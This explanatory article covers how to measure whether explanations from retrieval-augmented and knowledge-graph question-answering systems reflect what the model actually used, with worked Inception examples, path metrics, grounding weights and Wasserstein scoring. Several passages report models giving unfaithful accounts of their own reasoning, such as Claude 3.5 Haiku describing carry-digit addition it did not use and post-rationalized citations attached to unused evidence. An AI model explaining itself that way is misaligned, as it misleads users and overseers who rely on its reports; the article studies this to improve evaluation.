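# Measuring whether an explanation reflects what a retrieval-augmented or knowledge-graph question-answering system used

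## What explanation fidelity means

Explanation fidelity is the degree to which an explanation reflects what a model used to reach its answer. It matters most for systems that look things up before answering, because they usually show their evidence and readers tend to assume the answer was based on it. Many papers call this property faithfulness. Others use "faithfulness" or "fidelity" for different properties that are easier to measure, so a published score is hard to interpret without checking its formula.

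### How these systems answer and explain

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step to a language model. A retriever finds passages relevant to the question, a program adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced the name, described the design as combining two memories. Parametric memory is the information the model learned in training, stored in its weights. Non-parametric memory is the searchable collection, which people can inspect and replace as the world changes. The model can use both while it writes, and its output does not show which one a given fact came from.

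In knowledge-graph question answering, the collection is a graph of facts. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object. In the usual procedure, as described in *LSP-RAG* (2026), the system starts from the entities in the question, expands outward to collect a subgraph of relevant triples, and places those triples in the prompt as evidence. Many questions need several triples in a row. *ProgRAG* (2025) defines a reasoning path as a sequence of consecutive triples that leads from an entity in the question to the answer.

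Take the question "In which country was the director of *Inception* born?" and suppose the retrieved subgraph holds five triples:

- (Inception, directed by, Christopher Nolan)
- (Nolan, born in, London)
- (London, located in, United Kingdom)
- (Nolan, citizen of, United Kingdom)
- (Inception, starring, Leonardo DiCaprio)

The model answers "United Kingdom" and gives the first three triples, the stated path, as its reason. The citizenship triple gives another path to the same answer, and the DiCaprio triple is noise. Real subgraphs are much noisier. In a benchmark from *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025), the retriever that led to the most correct answers returned about 200 triples per question, only 1.3% of which the question required.

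Some systems explain an answer by printing a stated path, such as the one in *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) that runs from the pianist Dag Achatz through *Symphonic Dances* and *West Side Story* to the answer, *Romeo and Juliet*. Others write a rationale, a few sentences of step-by-step reasoning often called a chain of thought. Document-based systems mostly attach citations, which link a sentence to a passage. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that a rationale and a citation can fail independently. For example, a search agent can describe its searches accurately and then cite a passage it did not rely on, or reason poorly and cite the right one.

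### Three properties under one name

Support is the easiest of the three to check. Retrieved evidence supports a statement if it implies the statement, whether or not the model used that evidence. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, a toolkit for scoring RAG systems without reference answers, call an answer faithful when its claims follow from the retrieved context. Their method prompts a language model to split the answer into a set of statements *S*, then prompts it again to judge which of them the context supports. If *V* is the set that passes, the score is

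F = |V| / |S|.

A rationale for the *Inception* answer would break into three statements, one for each triple in the stated path. All three follow from the subgraph, so F = 3/3 = 1. This score doesn't depend on how the model arrived at "United Kingdom", so a model that ignored the subgraph and wrote the same rationale would also score 1.

Some faithfulness scores are looser still. The evaluation library DeepEval counts an answer as faithful if it makes no claims that contradict the context. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used this score to compare several retrieval strategies, which scored between 0.893 and 0.902. A control run in which the model received no context, and so had no evidence to use, scored highest, at 0.978, because there was nothing to contradict. The paper rightly treats this result as an artifact.

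Explanation fidelity here means how accurately an explanation reflects what causally influenced the system's answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) turns this into a comparison between the concepts that an explanation implies were influential and the concepts that truly were. The more these two sets of concepts differ, the less faithful the explanation.

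Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break the idea into four requirements, which carry over easily to the stated path:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters to the result. If someone could negate "Nolan was born in London" and still get "United Kingdom", that step is idle.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion rests on the stated steps and not on an ulterior factor, such as a hint elsewhere in the prompt.
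- **Completeness.** The explanation discloses every critical cause. A path without the citizenship triple fails here if the model relied on that triple.
- **Soundness.** The steps meet normal standards of correct reasoning.

Barez and colleagues seem undecided about whether an explanation must be sound. They call the four requirements jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly. The second position fits fidelity better. If a model inferred Nolan's birthplace from his citizenship, an explanation that reports this inference is faithful, even if the inference is poor.

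Surrogate fit is how well a simple model built to imitate a complicated one reproduces its responses. Jacovi and Goldberg note that part of the literature calls this "fidelity". They connect it to faithfulness through the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is a strong assumption, because different procedures can give the same outputs. *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE* (Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) uses "fidelity" in two senses. It defines faithfulness as how far an explanation reflects the model's true internal workings, and fidelity as the closeness of answers from altered graphs to the original answer. It then reports fidelity as R², the share of variation that a fitted regression accounts for, which does not evaluate the path that the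 system showed its user.

### How a path can be supported but unused

The stated path for *Inception* has full support whichever of the histories below produced the answer. The user sees the same answer and the same three triples in each case.

| What the model drew on | Answer correct? | Path has support? | Model used the path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three triples in the stated path | Yes | Yes | Yes |
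| Parametric memory: it already knew where Nolan was born | Yes | Yes | No |
| The citizenship triple, after finding the director | Yes | Yes | Only the first triple |
| The first two triples, plus its own knowledge that London is in the United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | In part |

A model may answer a question about any well-known fact from memory. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) tested four models on three question sets with no passage in the prompt. The models gave the correct answer a probability above 5%, averaged over its tokens, on 52% to 62% of questions. Although 5% is a low threshold for knowing something, the result means that a correct answer given with the passage present could often have come from memory. Cattaneo and colleagues found a similar pattern on Mintaka, a set of questions written by people. GPT-5-mini alone got at least one correct answer on 79.12%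 of questions, compared with 79.69% when it was given triples from a retriever called RoG. These totals do not show where any single answer came from, but they make it unlikely that most correct answers needed the graph.

How much a model can answer from memory depends on the questions. On the harder set that Cattaneo and colleagues generated from Wikidata, GPT-5-mini scored 31.44% alone and 78.24% with the best retriever, so much of its performance there clearly depended on the graph. Models also don't follow a fixed rule when they can use both memory and retrieved context. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) reports that models often rely more on the context when it conflicts with memory in fact-checking tasks, but lean more on memory in common-sense question answering, where conflicts are rarer. She concludes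 that how and when these systems use or ignore context is still poorly understood.

Real graphs also contain routes like the citizenship one. Cattaneo and colleagues call a connection a shortcut when it links the question to the answer in fewer steps than the intended path. One of their questions is about the country of the administrative region that includes Nieuw-Weerdinge, a place in the Netherlands. The intended path goes through the municipality of Emmen, but Wikidata also links Nieuw-Weerdinge directly to the Netherlands, and that shortcut is just as valid. Another question is about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The intended path goes through two generations to reach "saint". Gregory is also a saint, so a single triple about him gives the correct answer even though it doesn't establish the grandchild's status.

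Nolan's citizenship is closer to the Gregory case. People can be citizens of a country where they were not born, so the triple does not imply the answer. A model that relied on it would give the correct answer for a bad reason while presenting a good reason as its explanation.

### When a citation is faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the most usable definition for RAG. Let *s* be a statement that the model generates and *A* the set of documents retrieved as context. A citation that links *s* to a document *a* is faithful if:

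1. *a* belongs to *A*, so the system did retrieve it;
2. *a* supports *s*;
3. *a* causally affected *s*.

They call the second condition alone citation correctness, and most earlier evaluations measured only that. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) distinguish "Could this source support the claim?" from "Did this source cause the claim?" For a graph, the citation has to be the whole path, since no single triple in it implies that the director of *Inception* was born in the United Kingdom.

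Wallat and colleagues illustrate the definition with a question about the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's night-life. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already had the answer from training and then looked for a document that agreed, it may produce the same output with the same citation, which is then correct but unfaithful. It may also cite the night-life document only because the word "Berlin" appears there, and that citation is both incorrect and unfaithful. Answering first and attaching unused evidence afterwards is called post-rationalization.

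Because causal influence is hard to establish directly, Wallat and colleagues add two conditions that any faithful citation should meet:

1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either generate a different statement or change how it reaches the statement, for example by turning to other evidence or to its own memory.
2. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation, provided that the answer stays the same.

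Both conditions are necessary, but a citation could meet them and still be unfaithful. The "or" in the first condition makes it awkward to test. If someone changes Nolan's birthplace to Paris and the model still answers "United Kingdom", the model may never have used the birthplace triple, or it may have used it the first time and fallen back on the citizenship triple when the path broke. The second condition is easier to test. Wallat and colleagues based an experiment on it, planting words from an answer in other documents to see whether the citations moved.

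van Dort and Heuss conclude that outputs alone cannot settle the matter and that one has to look inside the model. They did so for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, swapping internal activations between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same entity appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the most decisive factors. This is one small model on single-fact questions, but it shows how citing can run partly apart from answering.

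### Plausible explanations and correct answers

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for keeping the two strictly separate. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge assumes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

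They also show why user studies do not help measure faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human ratings from tests of faithfulness. Raters cannot see the model's reasoning, so they can only judge whether the explanation seems reasonable.

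Language models are very good at seeming reasonable. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that demand for user-friendly interfaces may be raising plausibility at the expense of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying digits. Researchers often trust such accounts. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods with the help of a language model and found that 217 relied on the written reasoning as a real account of how the model worked.

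Answer correctness is also separate from fidelity. If the graph wrongly listed Paris as Nolan's birthplace and correctly placed Paris in France, a model that followed this path would answer "France", which is false, even though its stated path would be faithful. A model can also answer correctly without using the graph, so a correct answer doesn't show that the stated path is faithful. In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prompted GPT-4.1-mini with questions from a standard benchmark and no graph. It reached an F1 of 47.7 out of 100, a score that balances wrong answers against missing ones, entirely from parametric memory.

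Liu and colleagues give each answer a grounding weight: 1 if it came from executing a query on the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplied candidates and the model chose among them from its own knowledge, and 0 if the model answered from memory. This works well when a query returns the answer, because the log shows where the answer came from. But when the model reads triples in a prompt and writes freely, no log records which triples it used.

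The half weight reflects the fact that fidelity comes in degrees. A model that took Nolan's birthplace from the graph and London's country from memory used part of its stated path. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation method to be faithful everywhere, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input. Any such figure has to be an estimate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

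## Checking the stated path against the retrieved graph

The test of an explanation that takes the least compute is to compare its stated path with the triples in the model's input. This needs no further runs of the question-answering model, and it catches steps that the retrieved subgraph does not contain. If a path passes, the input supports it and the model could have used it, but may not have.

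### What to log

The comparison requires an accurate record of the model's input. A retriever may return 200 triples, and a program may shorten the list to fit the prompt, so the log should contain the text that reached the model. It should also include the rest of the prompt, including any worked examples, because the model can copy a step from them. The log should also record the model version, random seed, length limit and temperature, which controls how random the output is. At temperatures above zero, the same question can produce a different explanation on each run, so an evaluator has to pair each explanation with the context from its own run.

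TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) present *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating each stage of a graph-based RAG system. They say an evaluator needs to see the retrieved subgraph, the entities the system matched to the question, and the paths that connect them. With only the question and answer, an evaluator can score correctness but cannot locate a retrieval failure. In a small trial, the authors found that a capable model could still answer from parametric memory when retrieval had missed the evidence, so the answer did not reveal the failure. They also keep the source sentence for every triple when a language model built the graph from documents, so that people can check whether the triple is right.

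### Turning the explanation into triples

This step is trivial if the system prints its path as triples, but a prose rationale takes more work. For example, "Christopher Nolan directed *Inception*. He was born in London, which is in the United Kingdom" contains three triples in two sentences, and a person or program has to identify "he" as Nolan.

*GRAPHEVAL* (2026) uses a second language model, run at temperature zero, to break each reasoning step into subject-verb-object facts. Using a separate model is partly meant to avoid the bias of a model evaluating itself. The second model has to preserve the original dependencies between steps, because it could hide a gap in the explanation by filling in a missing link, or create one by dropping a clause.

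The next task is to find each extracted fact in the graph. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, did this for Freebase, a graph of about 126 million triples. For each reasoning step, they retrieved the ten triples with the most similar wording and scored each one as

score = (τ + ε₁ + ε₂) / 3.

τ is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the step and the triple. The other two terms measure, from 0 to 1, how fully the names of the triple's subject and object appear in the step. A step counted as a factual error if its score fell below 0.7.

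This formula barely checks the relation. When a step contains both names in full, ε₁ and ε₂ are both 1, so a cosine similarity of only 0.1 is enough to pass. The claim "Nolan was born in the United Kingdom" would almost certainly pass by matching the triple for his UK citizenship. An evaluator who needs to distinguish birth from citizenship should compare relations separately.

Nguyen and colleagues had two experts review the paths built from 100 ChatGPT responses. When the method labelled a path faithful, the experts agreed 95% of the time, but the method found only 84% of the paths they considered faithful. It also assumes that each step contains one triple. This held in almost all their cases because they had prompted the models for structured output, but the method would fail on the second sentence about Nolan.

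Inconsistent names also cause errors. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Did the director of *Inception* also direct *Interstellar*?" The retrieved subgraph includes both films, but no path connects them because the graph has separate nodes for "Chris Nolan" and "Christopher Nolan". A checker would reject a good explanation unless the two nodes were merged to restore the path.

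Merging too freely causes the opposite error. If a program merges London in Ontario with London in England, it creates a path that the original graph did not contain. It's safer to compare the graph's own identifiers, using a list of aliases to match names to identifiers. Even this can fail. Liu and colleagues note that many entities in knowledge graphs have no readable name and appear only as codes, so a rationale in plain English can't mention them.

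### Checking edges, connections and the answer

Once the explanation is a list of triples, the evaluator checks that:

1. each triple is in the logged subgraph;
2. each triple starts where the previous one ended;
3. the chain starts at an entity in the question and ends at the answer.

The checker should accept a relation written in reverse, since "Nolan directed *Inception*" and (Inception, directed by, Christopher Nolan) are the same fact.

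Path precision, coverage and Jaccard overlap turn the first check into numbers. Let *P* be the set of triples in the stated path and *G* the retrieved subgraph. Path precision is the share of the path that is in the subgraph:

path precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|.

Coverage is the share of the subgraph that is in the path:

coverage = |P ∩ G| / |G|.

Jaccard overlap divides the shared triples by all the distinct triples in either set:

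Jaccard overlap = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|.

The stated path for *Inception* has three triples, all of which are among the five in the subgraph. Its path precision is 3/3, and its coverage and Jaccard overlap are both 3/5. Suppose the explanation adds that London is the capital of the United Kingdom. This is true, but it is not in the subgraph, so path precision falls to 3/4. Coverage stays at 3/5, and Jaccard overlap falls to 3/6 because the path and subgraph together now contain six distinct triples.

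| Explanation | Path precision | Coverage | Jaccard overlap | Chain from film to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three-triple path | 3/3 | 3/5 | 3/5 | Yes |
| The same path, plus London as capital | 3/4 | 3/5 | 3/6 | Yes |
| All five retrieved triples | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | Yes, with irrelevant facts |
| Nolan directed it, DiCaprio starred in it, London is in the UK | 3/3 | 3/5 | 3/5 | No |

An explanation that copies the whole subgraph gets the maximum on all three scores, even though it includes an irrelevant fact about DiCaprio. A good explanation often has low coverage, because most of what a retriever returns is noise. With 200 retrieved triples, as in the benchmark by Cattaneo and colleagues, a perfect three-step path has a coverage of 1.5%. Jaccard overlap has the same problem, since it equals coverage whenever the whole path is in the subgraph. Both scores also fall if the retriever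 returns more triples and the explanation stays the same. Path precision is the most useful of the three, but it needs to be used with the connection check, because the explanation in the last row has perfect precision yet never links Nolan to London.

*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) reports broken connections separately, as the percentage of triples that break the chain. Its system constrains the model's output so that this hardly ever happens. The constraint is useful for readers, but it makes the connection check uninformative, because the model has to write a connected chain whether or not the chain influenced its answer.

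Jaccard overlap can also test the triple extractor. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues propose running the extractor several times on the same text and averaging the overlap between each pair of runs. If the runs produce different triples, some of the variation in path scores comes from the extractor.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the three checks in order, but against all of Freebase, because their models had answered without retrieval. Their results therefore show whether the graph as a whole supports a path. ChatGPT's F1 was 49.85 for answers and 37.13 for reasoning on one question set, ComplexWebQuestions, and 23.69 and 4.17 on another, GrailQA. Correct answers often came with paths that failed the checks. The size of the gap on GrailQA is less certain, because the experts reviewed only ComplexWebQuestions responses and matching errors could account for some of it.

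### Comparing with a reference path

Many benchmarks include an annotated path for each question, often called the gold path. Some evaluations compare the system's path with the gold path rather than with the retrieved subgraph. *PathRouter* (2026), for example, uses annotated supporting facts to measure what it calls path faithfulness.

*Theseus in the Graph* (Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) fully defines two such scores. Edge F1 combines precision, the share of the system's triples that are in the reference path, with recall, the share of the reference path's triples that the system found. Path edit distance counts the triple insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one path into the other, so lower is better. Suppose the reference for *Inception* is the three-triple path and the system goes from the film to Nolan and then to the United Kingdom through his citizenship.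 The paths share one triple, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and edge F1 is 0.4. The edit distance is 2, because turning the system's path into the reference takes one replacement and one insertion.

A question often has several valid paths. Hernandez and colleagues score the system against the valid path that fits best, but their set includes only paths that follow the annotated sequence of relations. They caution that other sound paths may exist, and that their scores measure agreement with the available references.

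Reference paths are derived from the question and the graph, without knowledge of what the model did. Nguyen and colleagues derived theirs from the database queries that came with the questions. In *Reliable Reasoning Path*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train their system on the shortest paths between the question entity and the answer, and call these paths reliable. But in the *Inception* subgraph, the shortest path goes through citizenship, which doesn't establish where Nolan was born. Hernandez and colleagues tested how well shortest paths match annotated paths on MQuAKE-ST, a question set built on Wikidata. The annotated paths average about 2.5 triples, and the shortest path to a correct answer differed from them by 1.67 edits on average.

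The more serious mistake is to treat the gold path as the path the model took, because a less faithful explanation can then score higher. Suppose a model relied on Nolan's citizenship. An explanation that states this path has an edge F1 of 0.4, while one that states the three-triple gold path has an edge F1 of 1, even though the model didn't use that path.

This mistake is harder to make when software records each move. *The Path Matters* (Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight small language models as navigators. At each step, a program showed the model the edges leading out of the current entity, and the model chose one and decided whether to stop. The entity where it stopped was the answer. All the models ran at temperature zero with the same seed, and the program displayed at most 200 edges at a time. The log records the route the software took, and in this design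 the route determines the answer. The path scores measure how closely that route matches the reference. They do not evaluate a written explanation or show why the model chose an edge.

On Kinship, a toy graph of 24 people, Ministral 3 8B answered the most questions correctly (94.1%). Gemma 4 E4B answered slightly fewer (91.1%) but had a better edit distance, 0.158 against 0.208. The gap in correct answers is only three of the 101 questions, and Ministral led on both measures on MQuAKE-ST. The earlier *Theseus* experiments by Hernandez and colleagues give clearer evidence that the two measures can diverge. MINERVA, a trained navigator, ranked a correct answer first on 94.1% of Kinship questions, with an average edit distance of 2.17. Another, SQUIRE, did so on only 40.9% but had a better edit distance of 1.69.

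*The Path Matters* also tested a more typical design, in which the model searches the graph, keeps the most promising paths and then writes an answer freely. The recorded path therefore no longer determines the answer. With three paths kept, Qwen3 8B's top path ended at a correct answer on 39.3% of questions, but the model's written answer was correct on 69.3%. The extra correct answers could have come from parametric memory or from other triples found during the search.

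### Recording where the answer came from

Liu and colleagues use software logs in another way, to give each answer a grounding weight. Their system, CCoR, logs one of three states for each question. To find which of Nate Robinson's teams has the fight song "Bow Down to Washington", CCoR ran a query that found eight candidate teams, then extended it to keep the one with that song, so the answer counts as *structured* (weight 1). If the search for the song had failed, the model would have picked from the eight teams itself, and the answer would have counted as *synthesis* (0.5). If the search for teams had failed, the answer would have counted as *parametric* (0).

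The Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR) is the average weight over *N* questions, where *wᵢ* is the weight for question *i*:

KGR = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N.

Faithful-F1 multiplies this by the answer score:

Faithful-F1 = KGR × F1.

On ComplexWebQuestions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the model, CCoR had a KGR of 69.1% and an F1 of 57.8, giving a Faithful-F1 of 39.9. An earlier system, Plan-on-Graph, had a KGR of 37.1% and a Faithful-F1 of 15.7. Prompting the model without a graph always gives a Faithful-F1 of 0, however many answers are correct.

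KGR measures the route the software took, which is strong evidence for structured answers. For the other two states, it records which fallback the program used. It never checks a rationale that the model writes for the user.

Faithful-F1 is harder to interpret because it multiplies two averages, KGR and F1. Suppose a system answers 100 questions with one correct answer each, 50 from the graph, all wrongly, and 50 from memory, all correctly. KGR and F1 are both 0.5, so Faithful-F1 is 0.25, even though none of the correct answers came from the graph. A system whose graph answers are all correct and whose memory answers are all wrong also scores 0.25. Reporting F1 separately for each state would distinguish the two systems.

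In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to add a provenance tag to each step of its reasoning, marking the step as either coming from the graph or inferred from the model's own knowledge. To test the tags, they took 300 questions on which the model had used both tags, removed the tags, and asked a stronger model, GPT6-Sol, whether the provided paths supported each claim.

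| Tag on the claim | Claims | Supported by the provided paths |
|---|---|---|
| From the graph | 1,745 | 1,414 (81.0%) |
| Inferred | 814 | 212 (26.0%) |

The tags are informative, since support is about three times as common among claims tagged as coming from the graph. Still, 331 of those claims had no support in the paths, so a reader who trusts the tag will be wrong about one time in five. Wu and colleagues conclude that the tags largely reflect the source of each claim, but their test measures only whether the paths support it. For the 212 supported claims tagged as inferred, the judge's verdict would be the same whether the model already knew the facts and tagged them correctly or read them in the paths and mislabelled them.

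Another reason for caution is that the model learned to tag by imitating explanations from a larger model, Qwen-72B-Instruct, which had seen the question, the correct answer and the candidate paths. When given paths from the graph, a version without tags answered about as well, with 68.1% correct on ComplexWebQuestions compared with 65.6% for the tagged version. The model also marks steps as effective or ineffective, depending on whether they contribute to the answer. These labels are closer to a claim about what the model used, but the test with GPT6-Sol did not cover them.

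## Computing cosine and Wasserstein scores

A checker that compares strings will reject a correct step if its wording differs from the graph's, as when a rationale contains "Nolan's birthplace is London" and the graph has (Nolan, born in, London). To compute a cosine or Wasserstein score, a program instead turns text or graph facts into vectors and measures how close the vectors are. The score is graded, but it depends heavily on which items get a vector and how the program pairs them.

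### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained model assigns to a word, a sentence or a graph node, so that items used in similar ways get similar numbers. *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of word2vec trained on about 100 billion words. Word2vec learns its vectors by predicting the words around each word. Arithmetic on these vectors can capture some relations between words. For example, the vector for Berlin, minus the one for Germany, plus the one for France, is close to the vector for Paris.

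Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Length has no effect, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1. Cosine distance is 1 − cos(u, v).

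The simplest way to score an explanation is to embed the whole explanation as one vector and all the evidence as another, then take the cosine between them. A program can also embed each sentence or triple separately and average the vectors for each side, which is called pooling. Both methods use a single vector to represent several claims.

Suppose an explanation makes two statements with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the evidence consists of two passages that both have the vector (0.707, 0.707). The explanation's average is (0.5, 0.5) and the evidence's is (0.707, 0.707). The two averages point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1, the highest possible score. Each statement has a cosine of only 0.707 with each passage, but averaging cancels out these differences.

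Pooling can still be useful. *LatentAudit* (2026) averages a model's internal activations over the answer and measures the distance from this average to the evidence. On one model, it detected unfaithful answers almost as well as a GPT-4o judge. An average may be enough to flag an answer that departs from the evidence, but it can't show which step of a path went wrong.

### The Wasserstein distance

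The Wasserstein distance keeps the items separate. Each item in the first set has a weight, and the calculation finds the way to move all of that weight onto the second set with the least total movement. It is also called the earth mover's distance because people often picture the calculation as moving one pile of earth to form another. The general problem of finding the best plan is called optimal transport.

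Let the first set contain items *xᵢ* with weights *aᵢ*, and the second contain items *yⱼ* with weights *bⱼ*. The weights in each set add up to 1. A coupling, or transport plan, is a table of amounts *πᵢⱼ* ≥ 0, each giving how much weight moves from *xᵢ* to *yⱼ*. It has to use up every starting weight and fill every target weight:

Σⱼ πᵢⱼ = aᵢ for every *i*, and Σᵢ πᵢⱼ = bⱼ for every *j*.

If *d* is the distance between two single items, called the ground distance, then

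W_p = (min over π of Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)^p)^(1/p).

With *p* = 1, this is the average distance the weight travels under the best plan. A larger *p* penalizes long moves more. The rest of this section uses *p* = 1.

In the example above, each statement has a weight of 1/2. The straight-line distance from (1, 0) to (0.707, 0.707) is

√(0.293² + 0.707²) ≈ 0.765,

and the distance from (0, 1) is the same. Every plan therefore costs 0.765, so the Wasserstein distance is about 0.77, even though the cosine of the averages is 1. Some of this contrast comes from comparing an angle with a straight-line distance, but not all of it. The straight-line distance between the two averages is only 0.29. Kusner and colleagues prove that the distance between averages can never exceed the transport distance, so pooling can hide a difference but can't create one.

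### Pairing by position is not optimal transport

The minimum in the formula matters. Take two sets of points on a line, {0, 2, 4} and {6, 1, 2}, with equal weights. A program that pairs them in the order listed gets

(|0 − 6| + |2 − 1| + |4 − 2|) / 3 = (6 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 3.

The best plan pairs 0 with 1, 2 with 2, and 4 with 6:

(1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1.

The Wasserstein distance is 1. Listing the second set as {1, 2, 6} would lower the position-based score from 3 to 1, although the set has not changed. Reordering the statements in an explanation could therefore change its position-based score. Pairing by position is one of the allowed plans, so it can overstate the Wasserstein distance but never understate it.

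This error is easy to make. The formula that Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues give for Wasserstein distance in KG-SMILE pairs items by position and has no minimization. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (2025) includes the minimization but leaves out the weight constraints, so the result is always 0, reached by moving no weight at all. The software behind either paper may do the calculation correctly, but anyone who implements either printed formula will not get a Wasserstein distance.

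### Choosing the items, weights and ground distance

Kusner and colleagues introduced word mover's distance, which applies optimal transport to words. It drops common words such as "the", weights each remaining word by its share of the text, and uses the straight-line distance between word vectors as the ground distance. They measured the distance from "The President greets the press in Chicago" to two sentences that share no content words with it, and got 1.07 for "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" and 1.63 for "The band gave a concert in Japan". The distance also breaks down into contributions from individual words, so an evaluator can see which words account for it.

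Word mover's distance ignores word order, so words are often the wrong items for a reasoning path. "Nolan directed *Inception*" and "*Inception* directed Nolan" have a distance of 0. Embedding whole sentences or triples keeps each claim together, but the score then depends on whether the embedding model gives these two sentences different vectors.

Wasserstein distance can also compare items other than pieces of text. In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) applied it to attention, the weights that a model places on source words while it writes. This method detected unfaithful summaries only slightly better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of about 57%. Their explanation is that a model can attend to the right words and still misstate their meaning.

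Weights matter most when the two sets differ in size. The shorter sentence "Obama speaks in Illinois" is 1.30 from the Chicago sentence, farther than the full version, because the weight on its three words has to be spread over four. The effect is much larger between a short path and a noisy subgraph. Suppose the items are equally weighted triples within each set, and the ground distance is 0 for identical triples and 1 for any others. The three-triple path for *Inception* is then 0.4 from the five-triple subgraph, because the two unused triples hold 2/5 of the weight. This distance equals one minus the path's coverage, so a large, noisy subgraph pushes it towards 1.

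Dropping the constraint on the evidence side fixes this. Each stated triple then moves to its nearest retrieved triple, and unused triples add nothing to the distance. Kusner and colleagues use this relaxation as a quick lower bound on word mover's distance, but for explanations it is often the better score. The *Inception* path now has a distance of 0. If the explanation adds that London is the capital of the United Kingdom, the distance is 1/4, which is one minus its path precision. With embedded triples, this one-sided distance works like path precision but gives partial credit for different wording. It also fails to detect missing steps, as path precision does.

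A compromise is to let some weight stay unmatched for a penalty. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier word-alignment method, OTAlign, that does this so that some words can have no counterpart. *Fused Partial Gromov-Wasserstein for Structured Objects* (2025) extends the idea to graphs. Allowing unmatched weight adds one more setting to choose and report.

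Cosine distance can replace straight-line distance as the ground distance, but the result changes. In the first example, the transport distance falls from 0.77 to 0.29 for the same vectors. Cosine distance also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. The distance from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is 1 directly, but only 0.59 by way of (0.707, 0.707). Togninalli, Ghisu and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels*, note that the Wasserstein distance is guaranteed to be a metric only if the ground distance is a metric. This is a minor problem for ranking explanations, but it matters for methods that rely on the triangle inequality, such as some search algorithms.

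### Turning a distance into a similarity

Many papers report a similarity, where higher means closer. There are several ways to convert a distance *D*, and they give very different numbers. For *D* = 0.765:

| Conversion | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 1 − D | 0.23 |
| 1 / (1 + D) | 0.57 |
| exp(−D) | 0.47 |
| exp(−5D²) | 0.05 |

All four conversions rank a set of non-negative distances in the same order, but the gaps between the scores differ in size, so this explanation would pass a threshold of 0.5 under one conversion and fail it under the other three. The order of averages over many questions can also change, because the curved conversions compress some distances more than others. The first conversion gives a negative score when *D* is above 1, which can easily happen with straight-line distances.

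*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* reports a score called Sentence Mover's Similarity, but the score is a distance, so lower values are better.

### Extending the scores to graphs

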